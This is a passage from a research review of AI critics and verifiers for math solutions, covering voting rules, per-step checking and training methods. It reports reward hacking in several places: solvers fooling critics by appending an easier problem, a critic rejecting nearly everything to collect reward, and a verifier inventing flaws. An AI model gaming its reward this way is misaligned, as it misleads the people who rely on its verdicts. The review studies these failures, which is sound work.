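| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 | about 76.4 | 85.8 | about 9.4 |

For the two open models, effort mattered more than size. gpt-oss-120B is about six times as large as gpt-oss-20B, but it scored less than two points higher when both ran at low effort. At low effort, it also scored nine points below the smaller model at high effort. An effort setting is not a token count, so these scores don't show how much accuracy each extra thousand tokens adds.

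In tests of newer models, more reasoning effort made critics more consistent but not always more accurate. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models to accept or reject olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They ran each check three times, and the models gave the same verdict all three times more often at higher effort. But the highest average balanced accuracy, 87.7%, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort.

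These results don't contradict each other, because a model can be consistently wrong. The prompts may also have affected the ranking, since the averages cover three of them. One prompt demanded a strict step-by-step check, which led models to reject many sound proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy at high effort by about 27 points, so the prompt can evidently affect accuracy more than the effort level does.

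### Majority votes

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether many short runs could replace a long one. They ran gpt-oss-20B 32 times per solution at low effort, repeatedly drew between 4 and 16 of those runs, and took the majority label for each step. The score hardly changed with more runs and stayed well below that of a single high-effort run. Their explanation is that a critic has to work through a solution in order, so time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgements.

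Simple arithmetic offers another explanation. A majority vote strengthens whatever the critic already does in most runs. Suppose a critic catches a certain error in 40% of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least three runs out of five catch it is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

If a critic catches an error in 40% of runs, a majority vote over five runs lowers the chance of catching it to 32%, and a vote over fifteen would lower it to 21%. For an error the critic catches in 60% of runs, a five-run vote raises the chance to 68%.

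Over a whole benchmark, these effects can cancel out. Suppose half the errors are easy and the critic catches each of them 80% of the time, while the other half are hard and it catches each of them 20% of the time. A single run then finds 50% of all errors on average. A majority vote over five runs finds 94% of the easy errors and 6% of the hard ones, which is still 50% overall.

Majority voting helps more on sound solutions than on flawed ones. If a critic raises false alarms on 5% of single runs, a majority vote over five runs lowers that rate to about 0.1%. But most critics already accept nearly all the correct steps in Hard2Verify, so voting can improve their accuracy on those steps only slightly. QwQ-32B-Preview gained more than 20 points from eight votes on ProcessBench, but its single runs were unusually unreliable on both sound and flawed solutions.

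Repeated judgements are more useful for ranking solutions than for accepting or rejecting them. If 60% of runs accept a flawed proof and 90% accept a sound one, a majority vote passes both, but ranking by acceptance rate still puts the sound proof first. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) used average verdicts this way to pick the best of several proofs. Results improved with up to 32 judgements per proof and then levelled off.

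### Rejecting a solution if any run objects

A stricter rule rejects a solution as soon as one run finds fault with it. If a single run has error recall a and acceptance rate b, then k independent runs have

error recall = 1 − (1 − a)^k and acceptance rate = b^k.

The table shows the effect for a hypothetical critic that judges whole solutions and has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% per run.

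| Runs | Error recall | Acceptance rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 73.5 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 85.7% | 89.5 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 77.4% | 86.9 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 59.9% | 74.9 |

With five runs, the critic catches 99% of flawed solutions but passes only 77% of sound ones. Balanced F1 peaks at three runs and falls almost to its starting value by ten.

Some uses justify more runs than balanced F1 would suggest. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes a solution to an olympiad problem, a verifier lists errors and gaps, and the model revises its work. An optional review removes mistaken complaints. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier in five runs out of five. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025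 International Mathematical Olympiad.

In a loop like this, a false alarm usually leads only to another round of revision, but a missed error can end the process with a wrong solution. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's accuracy. They report from long use that it seldom missed a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. It also flagged some gaps that mathematicians would not count as gaps.

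*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the any-objection rule on 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level proof problems. Extra runs steadily improved the score under this rule but made almost no difference under majority voting.

Another version uses less compute. The critic first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops after any round that finds an error. An obvious error therefore takes one check to find, and only proofs that pass the first two rounds need all seven checks. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, this method raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 76.8 to 83.3. Error recall rose from about 66% to 82%, and the acceptance rate fell from 92% to 85%.

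When tokens were weighted by price, both versions improved GPT-5-mini more cheaply than raising its effort setting did. This seems to contradict Pandit and colleagues, who found that longer runs helped but extra runs did not. They combined runs by majority vote, which probably explains most of the difference. The tasks also differed, because Huang, Tang and colleagues asked only for a verdict on the whole proof.

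Part of the drop in acceptance may come from mistakes in the human grades. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed a sample of proofs that graders had marked as sound but critics had rejected. In 8 of 10 cases for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 9 of 20 for GPT-5, the critic had found a critical error that the graders had missed. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in only 1 of 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were baseless. The team was reviewing its own method. It also looked mainly at rejections, so the review provides little evidence about flawed proofs that both graders and critics had passed.

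The rule is less suitable for the first-error task, where the critics have to agree on a step. The natural way to combine several objections is to take the earliest, but then one premature objection makes the result wrong. Suppose each run flags the right step in 60% of flawed solutions and an earlier, sound step in 10%. Five independent runs combined this way give the right answer only if none flags an earlier step and at least one flags the right step. The chance of that is 0.9⁵ − 0.3⁵, or about 59%, which is no better than a single run.

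### Runs that repeat the same mistakes

All these figures assume that runs are independent, but runs of one model on the same solution tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a critic with 60% recall catches the same 60% of flawed solutions on every run, so five runs together catch 60% of them rather than 99%. If its false alarms always fall on the same 5% of sound solutions, five runs still pass 95% of sound solutions rather than 77%. Correlation between runs therefore reduces both the number of extra flawed solutions the any-objection rule catches and the number of extra false alarms it raises.

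Majority voting helps less when a model repeats the same mistakes across runs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs by gpt-oss models for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them. If each run had independently had the same chance of passing any proof, a majority vote over five runs would have passed about one. Voting did not fix the problem, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution. GPT-5 seems to have passed the same few proofs repeatedly.

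*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can reduce accuracy if they share blind spots. If each of five judges has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority has a 68% chance of accepting it, even if the judges decide independently.

The benefit of extra runs depends heavily on the material. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, counted an error as found if any of several runs reported it. On Hard2Verify, eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 mathematics papers with 109 known errors, which the papers' authors had later corrected, eight runs missed roughly 40%. The critic also reported several other problems per paper, some of which may be real errors that the authors never disclosed.

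Repeated runs helped even less on AI-written proofs of research problems. Barkallah and colleagues took 16 proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors, and gave them to GPT-5.5 at high effort with web search. A single run found 54% of the errors, and more runs added almost nothing. If each run had missed errors independently, two runs would have found 79% and three would have found 90%. The test was small, but the result fits the finding by Naik and colleagues that higher effort makes a model's verdicts more alike, which leaves less to gain from repeated runs.

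One remedy is to vary the instructions so that the runs look for different things. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to write twelve prompts for gpt-oss-120B. One has the critic look for counterexamples to each lemma, and another has it try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs. Across the twelve prompts, the critic found all but 3 of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors using reference proofs, and the team checked 15 of its annotations.

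With some of these prompts, the critic also rejected up to 37% of sound proofs. For verdicts, Naik and colleagues therefore used a different set of twelve calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and rejected a proof if the critic objected in at least five. If the calls were independent, this rule would catch 56% of errors that each call had a 40% chance of catching, and it would almost never reject a sound proof if each call had a 5% chance of a false alarm. On one set of proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

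### A separate run for each step

A critic can also use its extra runs to judge different parts of a solution. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested this on ProcessBench. In each run, the critic receives the problem and the solution up to a certain step, and judges only that step. Its answer is the earliest step it rejects. ProcessBench solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so this takes about as many runs as a vote over eight judgments of the whole solution. The table gives average balanced F1.

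| Critic | One run | Eight votes | One run per step | Eight votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

With a similar number of runs, all four critics scored 0.8 to 3.9 points higher when judging steps separately than when voting. Voting on each step added another 3 to 9 points but took about 60 runs per solution. All three 32-billion-parameter critics then scored higher than the best trained step scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 with a single pass.

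The critics paid closer attention this way, but they could not compare a solution's final answer with their own until the last step. They still improved, which suggests that comparing answers was not essential to their success.

The chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also improved, from 45.0 with one run to 60.0 with one run per step. Reasoning training may therefore help a critic partly by teaching it to examine every step, which a chat model can be made to do by running it on each step separately. Even with one run per step, the chat model remained far behind the reasoning-trained models of its size.

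Separate runs helped most on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 70.3 with a separate run for each step and 57.8 with eight votes. On grade-school problems, voting did better, scoring 88.0 against 81.7. This may be because each additional judgement is another chance of a false alarm. If a critic has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it passes 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 67% of correct twenty-step solutions. On easy problems, where a single run already finds most errors, the extra false alarms can outweigh the benefit of separate runs.

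Much of the same study concerns how well a critic can choose the best of several answers. Under a fixed compute budget, reasoning critics choosing among 8 answers picked a correct one more often than step scorers and other one-pass scorers choosing among 64, by 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points. This result is not evidence about how well critics locate errors.

Asking a critic to label every step within a single run also makes it attend to each one, and uses less compute. This change raised first-error scores on Hard2Verify for GPT-5 and for gpt-oss-20B (from 45.3 to 57.8), but lowered the chat model Kimi K2's from 31.4 to 23.3. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling forces a closer look at each step, which helps only critics strong enough to judge the steps.

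On long proofs, the results for separate runs are mixed. When Mahdavi and colleagues judged each step separately and accepted a proof only if every step passed, the proofs they accepted were more often correct, but they also rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell.

Checking a proof is also difficult when a step depends on something much earlier. Barkallah and colleagues address this by having a model rewrite the proof as a series of self-contained blocks. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The critic then checks each block in a separate run, taking the results it relies on as given. A final run matches the objections to the original proof and discards those too minor to count.

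In one olympiad proof, an early proposition showed that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma relied on it as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The rewritten proof put the proposition next to the argument that misused it, and the critic detected the mismatch.

On Hard2Verify, with eight runs, this method found about as many wrong steps as ordinary checking and flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Judging the original steps one at a time, with or without the rest of the solution for context, worked less well. On the research proofs, a single round of block checks found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary check. More rounds raised this to 71%, about one more error out of 24, so adding rounds helped less than switching to block checks.

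### Why long checks often fail

Some evidence suggests that critics can reason for too long. Khalifa and colleagues measured the length of checks by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model not specially trained as a critic, on the olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. Its accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens. Its inaccurate checks were spread more evenly across lengths, apart from a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens.

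This does not show that the extra length caused the failures. Harder solutions take longer to check, and critics get more of them wrong at any length. Suppose a critic judges 90% of easy solutions correctly, using 2,000 tokens on each, and 50% of hard ones, using 7,000 tokens on each. Its long checks are less accurate than its short ones, even if stopping at 2,000 tokens would have reduced its accuracy on the hard solutions to 30%.

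In other cases, the failure makes the check long. Khalifa and colleagues found checks in which the model repeated itself or kept trying new approaches until it ran out of tokens. Checks that hit the token limit all have about the same length, which may explain the sharp peak.

Testing whether length itself reduces accuracy requires giving the same critic different reasoning budgets for the same solutions. Pandit and colleagues did this with effort settings, and the higher settings gave better results. A larger budget would not help a critic that is stuck in a loop, but fine-tuning on short, accurate checks removed much of the looping in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For a critic without such training, an unusually long check is still a useful warning sign, whatever its cause.

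### Checking or solving again on a fixed budget

When a problem has a short final answer, the tokens spent on a critic could instead pay for more attempts at the problem. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, the total cost is proportional to

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With checks twice as long as solutions, 8 solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 520 solutions without checks.

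The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 chat model, to solve competition problems from MATH, and a fine-tuned copy of the model to write checks of the solutions. Choosing the solution with the best average verdict from 32 checks was as accurate as a majority vote over four times as many solutions. However, when the compute used for the checks was included, this method needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. It eventually beat the best result from voting by 3.8%, but with 128 times the compute.

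Voting is hard to beat at first because each new solution adds a vote for little extra compute. Voting stops improving at about 128 solutions, and checking becomes the better use of extra compute only after that point. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. Singhi and colleagues found the same overall pattern with larger models and with the reasoning-trained QwQ-32B. This pattern also fits the timings by Montgomery and colleagues, in which the reasoning verifier Heimdall overtook methods that use less compute only above about 22 minutes per problem.

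They then worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as C^a and the best number of checks per solution as C^b, where a was 1.5 to 2 times b. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.4, for example, the best use of 100 times as much compute would be to generate about 16 times as many solutions and check each one about 6 times as often.

Even a single additional check may be worth less than a longer first attempt. Dip and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens for each of 500 MATH problems, and it solved 59.0%. Having the model check every answer and correct it if necessary raised this to 75.5%, at an average of 8,125 tokens per problem. Doubling the token limit on the first attempt instead gave 76.0%, at an average of 5,124 tokens. Many of the failed first attempts had run out of tokens, so checking probably helped partly by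 giving the model a chance to finish solving the problem.

Checking also turned right answers into wrong ones on 2.2% of the problems. On common-sense questions, where few attempts are likely to run out of tokens, checking lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

These comparisons don't apply directly to proofs, which have no final answer to vote on. Generating more proofs helps little without a way to tell which ones are correct. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B write 256 proofs, narrow them down to 16 by comparing pairs, and judge each of those 32 times. The proof it rated highest on average was correct in half of the trials, while a method without this extra computation never produced a correct proof.

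## Training reasoning models to be critics

Training on problem-solving alone does not make a model a reliable critic. Several groups have therefore trained models further as critics, either by fine-tuning them on examples of good critiques or by rewarding good critiques through reinforcement learning.

### Unusable verdicts and sensitive prompts

Khalifa and colleagues asked four reasoning models with no training as critics to comment on each step of a solution and end with a yes or no. Many outputs had no usable verdict. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave no usable verdict on 13.3% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 18.6% of the Omni-MATH ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family gave none more than half the time. In one case, QwQ-32B-Preview was checking work on f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and got stuck restating the problem.

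Changing a few words of the prompt could also move scores by 3 to 4 points, and changing what the critic had to produce had a much larger effect. On Omni-MATH, QwQ scored 69.0 when told to look for the first wrong step before giving its verdict, 55.5 when told to comment on each step, and 36.6 when told to label every step. With the best of these prompts, 16.8% of QwQ's outputs were still unusable.

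### ThinkPRM: fine-tuning on a thousand checks

ThinkPRM, the generative step scorer that Khalifa and colleagues built, learns from written checks, which they produced as follows:

- They took problems and solutions, some of them incomplete, from the human-labelled PRM800K.
- QwQ-32B-Preview wrote four checks of each solution. Each check commented on the steps in order, labelled them correct or incorrect, and was supposed to stop at the first incorrect one.
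- They kept a check only if every label was readable and matched the human label, and if the check had at most 4,096 tokens.
- They stopped at 1,000 checks, split about evenly between sound and flawed solutions. These contain about 8,000 step labels, of which 625 mark an error.
- They fine-tuned the four reasoning models to write checks like these.

Because the filter compares every label, in the cosine problem it would keep a check that accepts steps 0 and 1 and rejects step 2, but discard one that wrongly rejects step 1, even though that check is right that the solution fails. A looser filter that requires only the last label to agree with the final answer would keep both. Khalifa and colleagues got 128,000 checks with the looser filter and 65,000 with the strict one, but the smaller set produced a scorer that was better at guiding a search for correct answers.

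The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning on the 1,000 checks, with the share of unusable outputs in brackets.

| Model | OlympiadBench, before | OlympiadBench, after | Omni-MATH, before | Omni-MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 (55.1%) | 75.7 (2.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 (20.9%) | 74.0 (1.4%) |
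| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) | 85.7 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 (10.9%) | 73.2 (7.9%) |

These scores appear to measure verdicts on whole solutions rather than the ability to locate the first error. The critics answered yes or no for each solution, and Khalifa and colleagues report random-guessing scores of 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH. Accepting solutions by coin flip would give an ordinary F1 of about 40 and 33 on those sets, with sound solutions as the positive class, whereas chance in the first-error task is about 10. The table is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning improved the critics' verdicts on problems harder than those in the training data. It doesn't show whether they found the right step, even though the filter selected for that.

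The choice of prompt also inflates the gain, because the "before" columns use the plain yes-or-no prompt. When prompted to look for the first wrong step, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 and 76.6 before fine-tuning. Measured against those scores, fine-tuning adds between 9 and 10 points instead of 15 to 18.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained a one-pass step scorer from the same 14-billion-parameter model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench with 8,000 labels, about 1% as many. But ThinkPRM also learned from text written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the 8,000 labels don't include the human labels used to decide which of that model's checks to discard. A better explanation is that reasoning models can already check solutions to some extent and need only a few examples to do it in a consistent form.

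Fine-tuning also made longer checks more useful. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions, Khalifa and colleagues lengthened the checks with phrases such as "Let's verify again". At the same token budget, ThinkPRM scored 7.2% higher than the untrained critic, whose score began to fall beyond 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM also beat the one-pass scorer by 15 points.

Outside mathematics, ThinkPRM was tested only on picking the best of several answers. It beat the one-pass scorer by 8% on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on programming problems. The physics set had only 86 questions, so the 8% lead is about seven questions. Training on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved its choices in mathematics further but made them somewhat worse in other subjects.

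Because ThinkPRM writes its judgments in sequence, it is more likely to label a step incorrect after labelling an earlier one incorrect, and its scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. This clustering makes the scores less useful for ranking solutions.

### ScalePRM: replacing human labels with more checking

ThinkPRM's filter needs human labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid using human labels or answer keys by having a model check each solution more thoroughly. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked them.

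They compared two main ways of improving on a single check. In the first, Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote set each step's label. They then picked one written check whose labels all matched the majority. In the second, the same model criticised its own first check, looking for missed errors, false alarms and bad reasoning, and merged the criticism into a revised check. This critique of a critique needs three calls to the model rather than 16.

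Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the results to make two critics. One wrote only step labels, and the other explained each label before giving it. Both start from a chat model, so the experiment tests training data for critics, not reasoning training. The scores are balanced F1 on the first-error task, averaged over ProcessBench.

| Checks used for training | Labels only | Explanations and labels |
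|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the verdict, then criticism and revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check, with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Criticising the first check added about two points, and voting on each step added four to six. The vote used over five times as many calls, so the table does not show which method uses compute better. Adding criticism after a vote on the verdict helped one version of the critic slightly and hurt the other.

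Giving the checker the correct answer worked less well than voting on steps. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer draws the checker's attention to the outcome, so it passes bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer and rejects good steps in solutions that don't. They also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the model's labels. The step vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched on 76%.

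This gain in locating errors was largest on hard problems. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score rose from 69.3 to 72.0 on grade-school problems and from 41.3 to 65.7 on Omni-MATH in the best trained version. Only some of that improvement came from the larger model that wrote the checks. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did the checking itself, voting on steps still produced a critic that averaged 65.1, up from 52.2 before training.

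The critic that wrote explanations was more useful for training a solver than the labels-only critic, even though the labels-only critic was better at locating errors. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each critic, rewarding it for solutions the critic accepted. The solver averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems with the critic that wrote explanations and 44.1% with the labels-only critic. The latter was about the same as the 43.9% it reached when an answer key supplied the reward.

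Solvers also learned to fool the critics. Without strict rules on format, a solver would attempt the assigned problem and then add a different problem that it could solve. The critic gave such responses full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. ProcessBench contains no solutions written to deceive a critic, so a critic that scores well on it may still be fooled in this way.

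### What reinforcement learning can reward

Fine-tuning teaches a critic to imitate checks that someone has selected. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own checks, and the reward can depend on the verdict, the location of the error or the quality of the critique. The table applies each kind of reward to four invented critiques of the cosine solution, in which step 2 uses a false identity.

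| Critique | Reward for verdict | Reward for location | Reward for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the solution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects it because step 1 should have subtracted 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects step 2 because the identity holds only for acute angles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects step 2 because the identity lacks a minus sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second critique is wrong about the mathematics, since step 1 is correct, but it earns the same reward for its verdict as the last one. Training usually rewards verdicts because they are easy to grade. An answer key is enough for many problems, while rewarding locations requires step labels, and rewarding quality requires a judge that can tell good critiques from bad ones.

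### Rewarding only the verdict

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained critics with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters this way. They first fine-tuned them on critiques written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was given a correct solution for reference. They kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the answer key. When they checked samples of 30 by hand, only 77% to 80% of the critiques were accurate, so roughly one in five had faulty content despite a correct verdict. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only the verdict, so it did not directly penalize such faults.

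When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the critic soon learned to reject nearly every solution, which earned the reward about three times out of four without any checking. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

Grading solutions only by whether their final answers match the answer key also causes a problem that balancing cannot fix. The critic loses reward when it correctly objects to a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Such solutions are common on hard problems, as the ProcessBench labels showed.

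Yang and colleagues tested their critics by using them to choose answers. For each problem, a solver wrote 16 solutions and the critic wrote 16 critiques of each. The share of favourable critiques a solution received determined the weight of its vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over five sets of problems.

| Method | 1.5B solver and critic | 7B solver and critic |
|---|---|---|
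| Majority vote without a critic | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Vote weighted by the fine-tuned critic | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Vote weighted by the critic after reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 63.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped, but with 256 critiques per problem, the gain over a plain vote was at most 2.5 points. The critics were more useful for deciding when not to answer. Yang and colleagues scored a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as -1 and an abstention as 0. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the smaller system's score rose from 11.4 with a plain vote to 32.7 with the critics, and the larger system's rose from 23.6 to 31.3.

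The critics improved on the plain vote by about two points on OlympiadBench, so the benefit extended to harder problems. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the critics could locate errors.

### Checking in two directions with tools

*AgentV-RL* also rewards only the verdict but gives the critic a more demanding procedure. One model, Qwen3-4B, plays two roles. In the forward role, it goes through the solution from the start and checks whether each step follows from the ones before. In the backward role, it starts from the final answer, works out what must be true for that answer to be right, and checks whether the solution meets all the conditions in the problem. In both roles, it plans its checks, carries them out with up to three calls to Python, and then gives a verdict.

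In the cosine problem, the critic would earn its full reward by substituting the answer 28 into the equation, even though this backward check doesn't identify the wrong step.

The researchers first used fine-tuning on 15,000 checks with correct verdicts. They then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. To test the result, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 128 solutions per problem and had each critic choose one.

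| Critic | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 92.2 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with AgentV-RL | 93.3 | 79.0 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (one-pass step scorer) | 95.4 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 46.7 |

Training helped most on AIME, the hardest set, where the trained critic chose a correct answer for 16 of 30 problems and the untrained critic for 11. On grade-school problems, the one-pass scorer still did better. *AgentV-RL* highlights a gain of 25.2 points on MATH-500 over a weak scorer of whole solutions. The gain over the untrained Qwen3-4B is 6.6 points. Little of that gain comes from using Python, since the critic scored 77.4 without tools. The two-way check used 8,349 tokens on average, more than three times as many as an ordinary check.

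The critic's feedback also helped the solver revise its work. After one round, the solver got 84.2% of the MATH-500 problems right, compared with 80.0% when the untrained Qwen3-4B gave the feedback. On Gaokao 2023, the figures were 75.6% and 64.9%. These gains are weak evidence that the critic can find errors. Good feedback may well include the location of the error, but a critic that has solved the problem could also improve the revision by passing on its own answer.

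A separate test measured the critic's verdicts directly. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 70.9% on programs and from 40.0% to 66.0% on questions that require combining several facts. The trained critic could search the web when judging answers to the questions, which may account for much of the second gain. Like *Critique to Verify*, *AgentV-RL* does not report how often the critic names the right step.

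### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a second critic to check the first, which could reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Their system works on proofs, which can't be graded with an answer key, so mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed.

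The first critic, which they call the verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score. It initially earned

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the experts' score and s′ the verifier's, provided that its output was in the right format. Shao and colleagues saw that a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the problems.

They therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques, and trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It checks whether each reported problem exists and whether the problems justify the score. The verifier's new reward is R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the rewards for a proof with one minor gap, which experts would score 0.5, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

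| Verifier's critique | Score given | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the real gap and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports no gap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows that the meta-verifier does not penalize missed errors, because it is instructed to judge only the problems that the verifier reports. If the verifier reports none, the meta-verifier must treat the critique as reasonable even when the proof contains obvious errors. Missed errors therefore lower the verifier's reward only through the score, and a verifier that overlooks the gap entirely receives the same reward as one that finds it but also reports a gap that doesn't exist.

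Dividing the work this way is practical because deciding whether a reported problem is real is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues report that models also learn it from fewer examples. The division also offsets the false alarms that are the main drawback of the any-objection rule. To label new proofs, the system runs the verifier many times and has the meta-verifier vote on each objection. A proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques support, or a 1 if no objection is confirmed. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling.

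With the new reward, the average quality grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. The verifier gave better reasons for its verdicts and invented fewer problems. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the rise may reflect quirks in the meta-verifier's grading. Shao and colleagues do not report what share of real errors the verifier finds.

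They also used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. Without special training, that model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore made it assess each proof it wrote, with the reward

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and s′ the score the model gives itself. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

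The finished model wrote and checked proofs for recent competitions. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64 times and revised the best ones, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the others it usually identified real flaws in its own attempts. The critic was useful on much harder material than the school-level problems in most of these experiments, mainly for selecting and improving proofs. How much it contributed is unclear, because Shao and colleagues did not run the same search with a critic trained on scores alone.

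## Checking the long reasoning traces of other reasoning models

A reasoning model produces a trace, often thousands of tokens of attempts, doubts, checks and corrections, before it presents a finished solution. Finding where the model went wrong, or training a smaller model on its working, requires a critic that can review the trace itself.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, the first large test of how well critics check long reasoning traces. Reasoning-trained critics had clearly outperformed chat models on the short solutions in ProcessBench, but they had no advantage on DeltaBench.

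### Why the first wrong step is a poor target

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that reasoning traces branch, return to earlier steps and revise assumptions. Each step tends to serve the immediate task, so the trace as a whole is less coherent than a finished solution.

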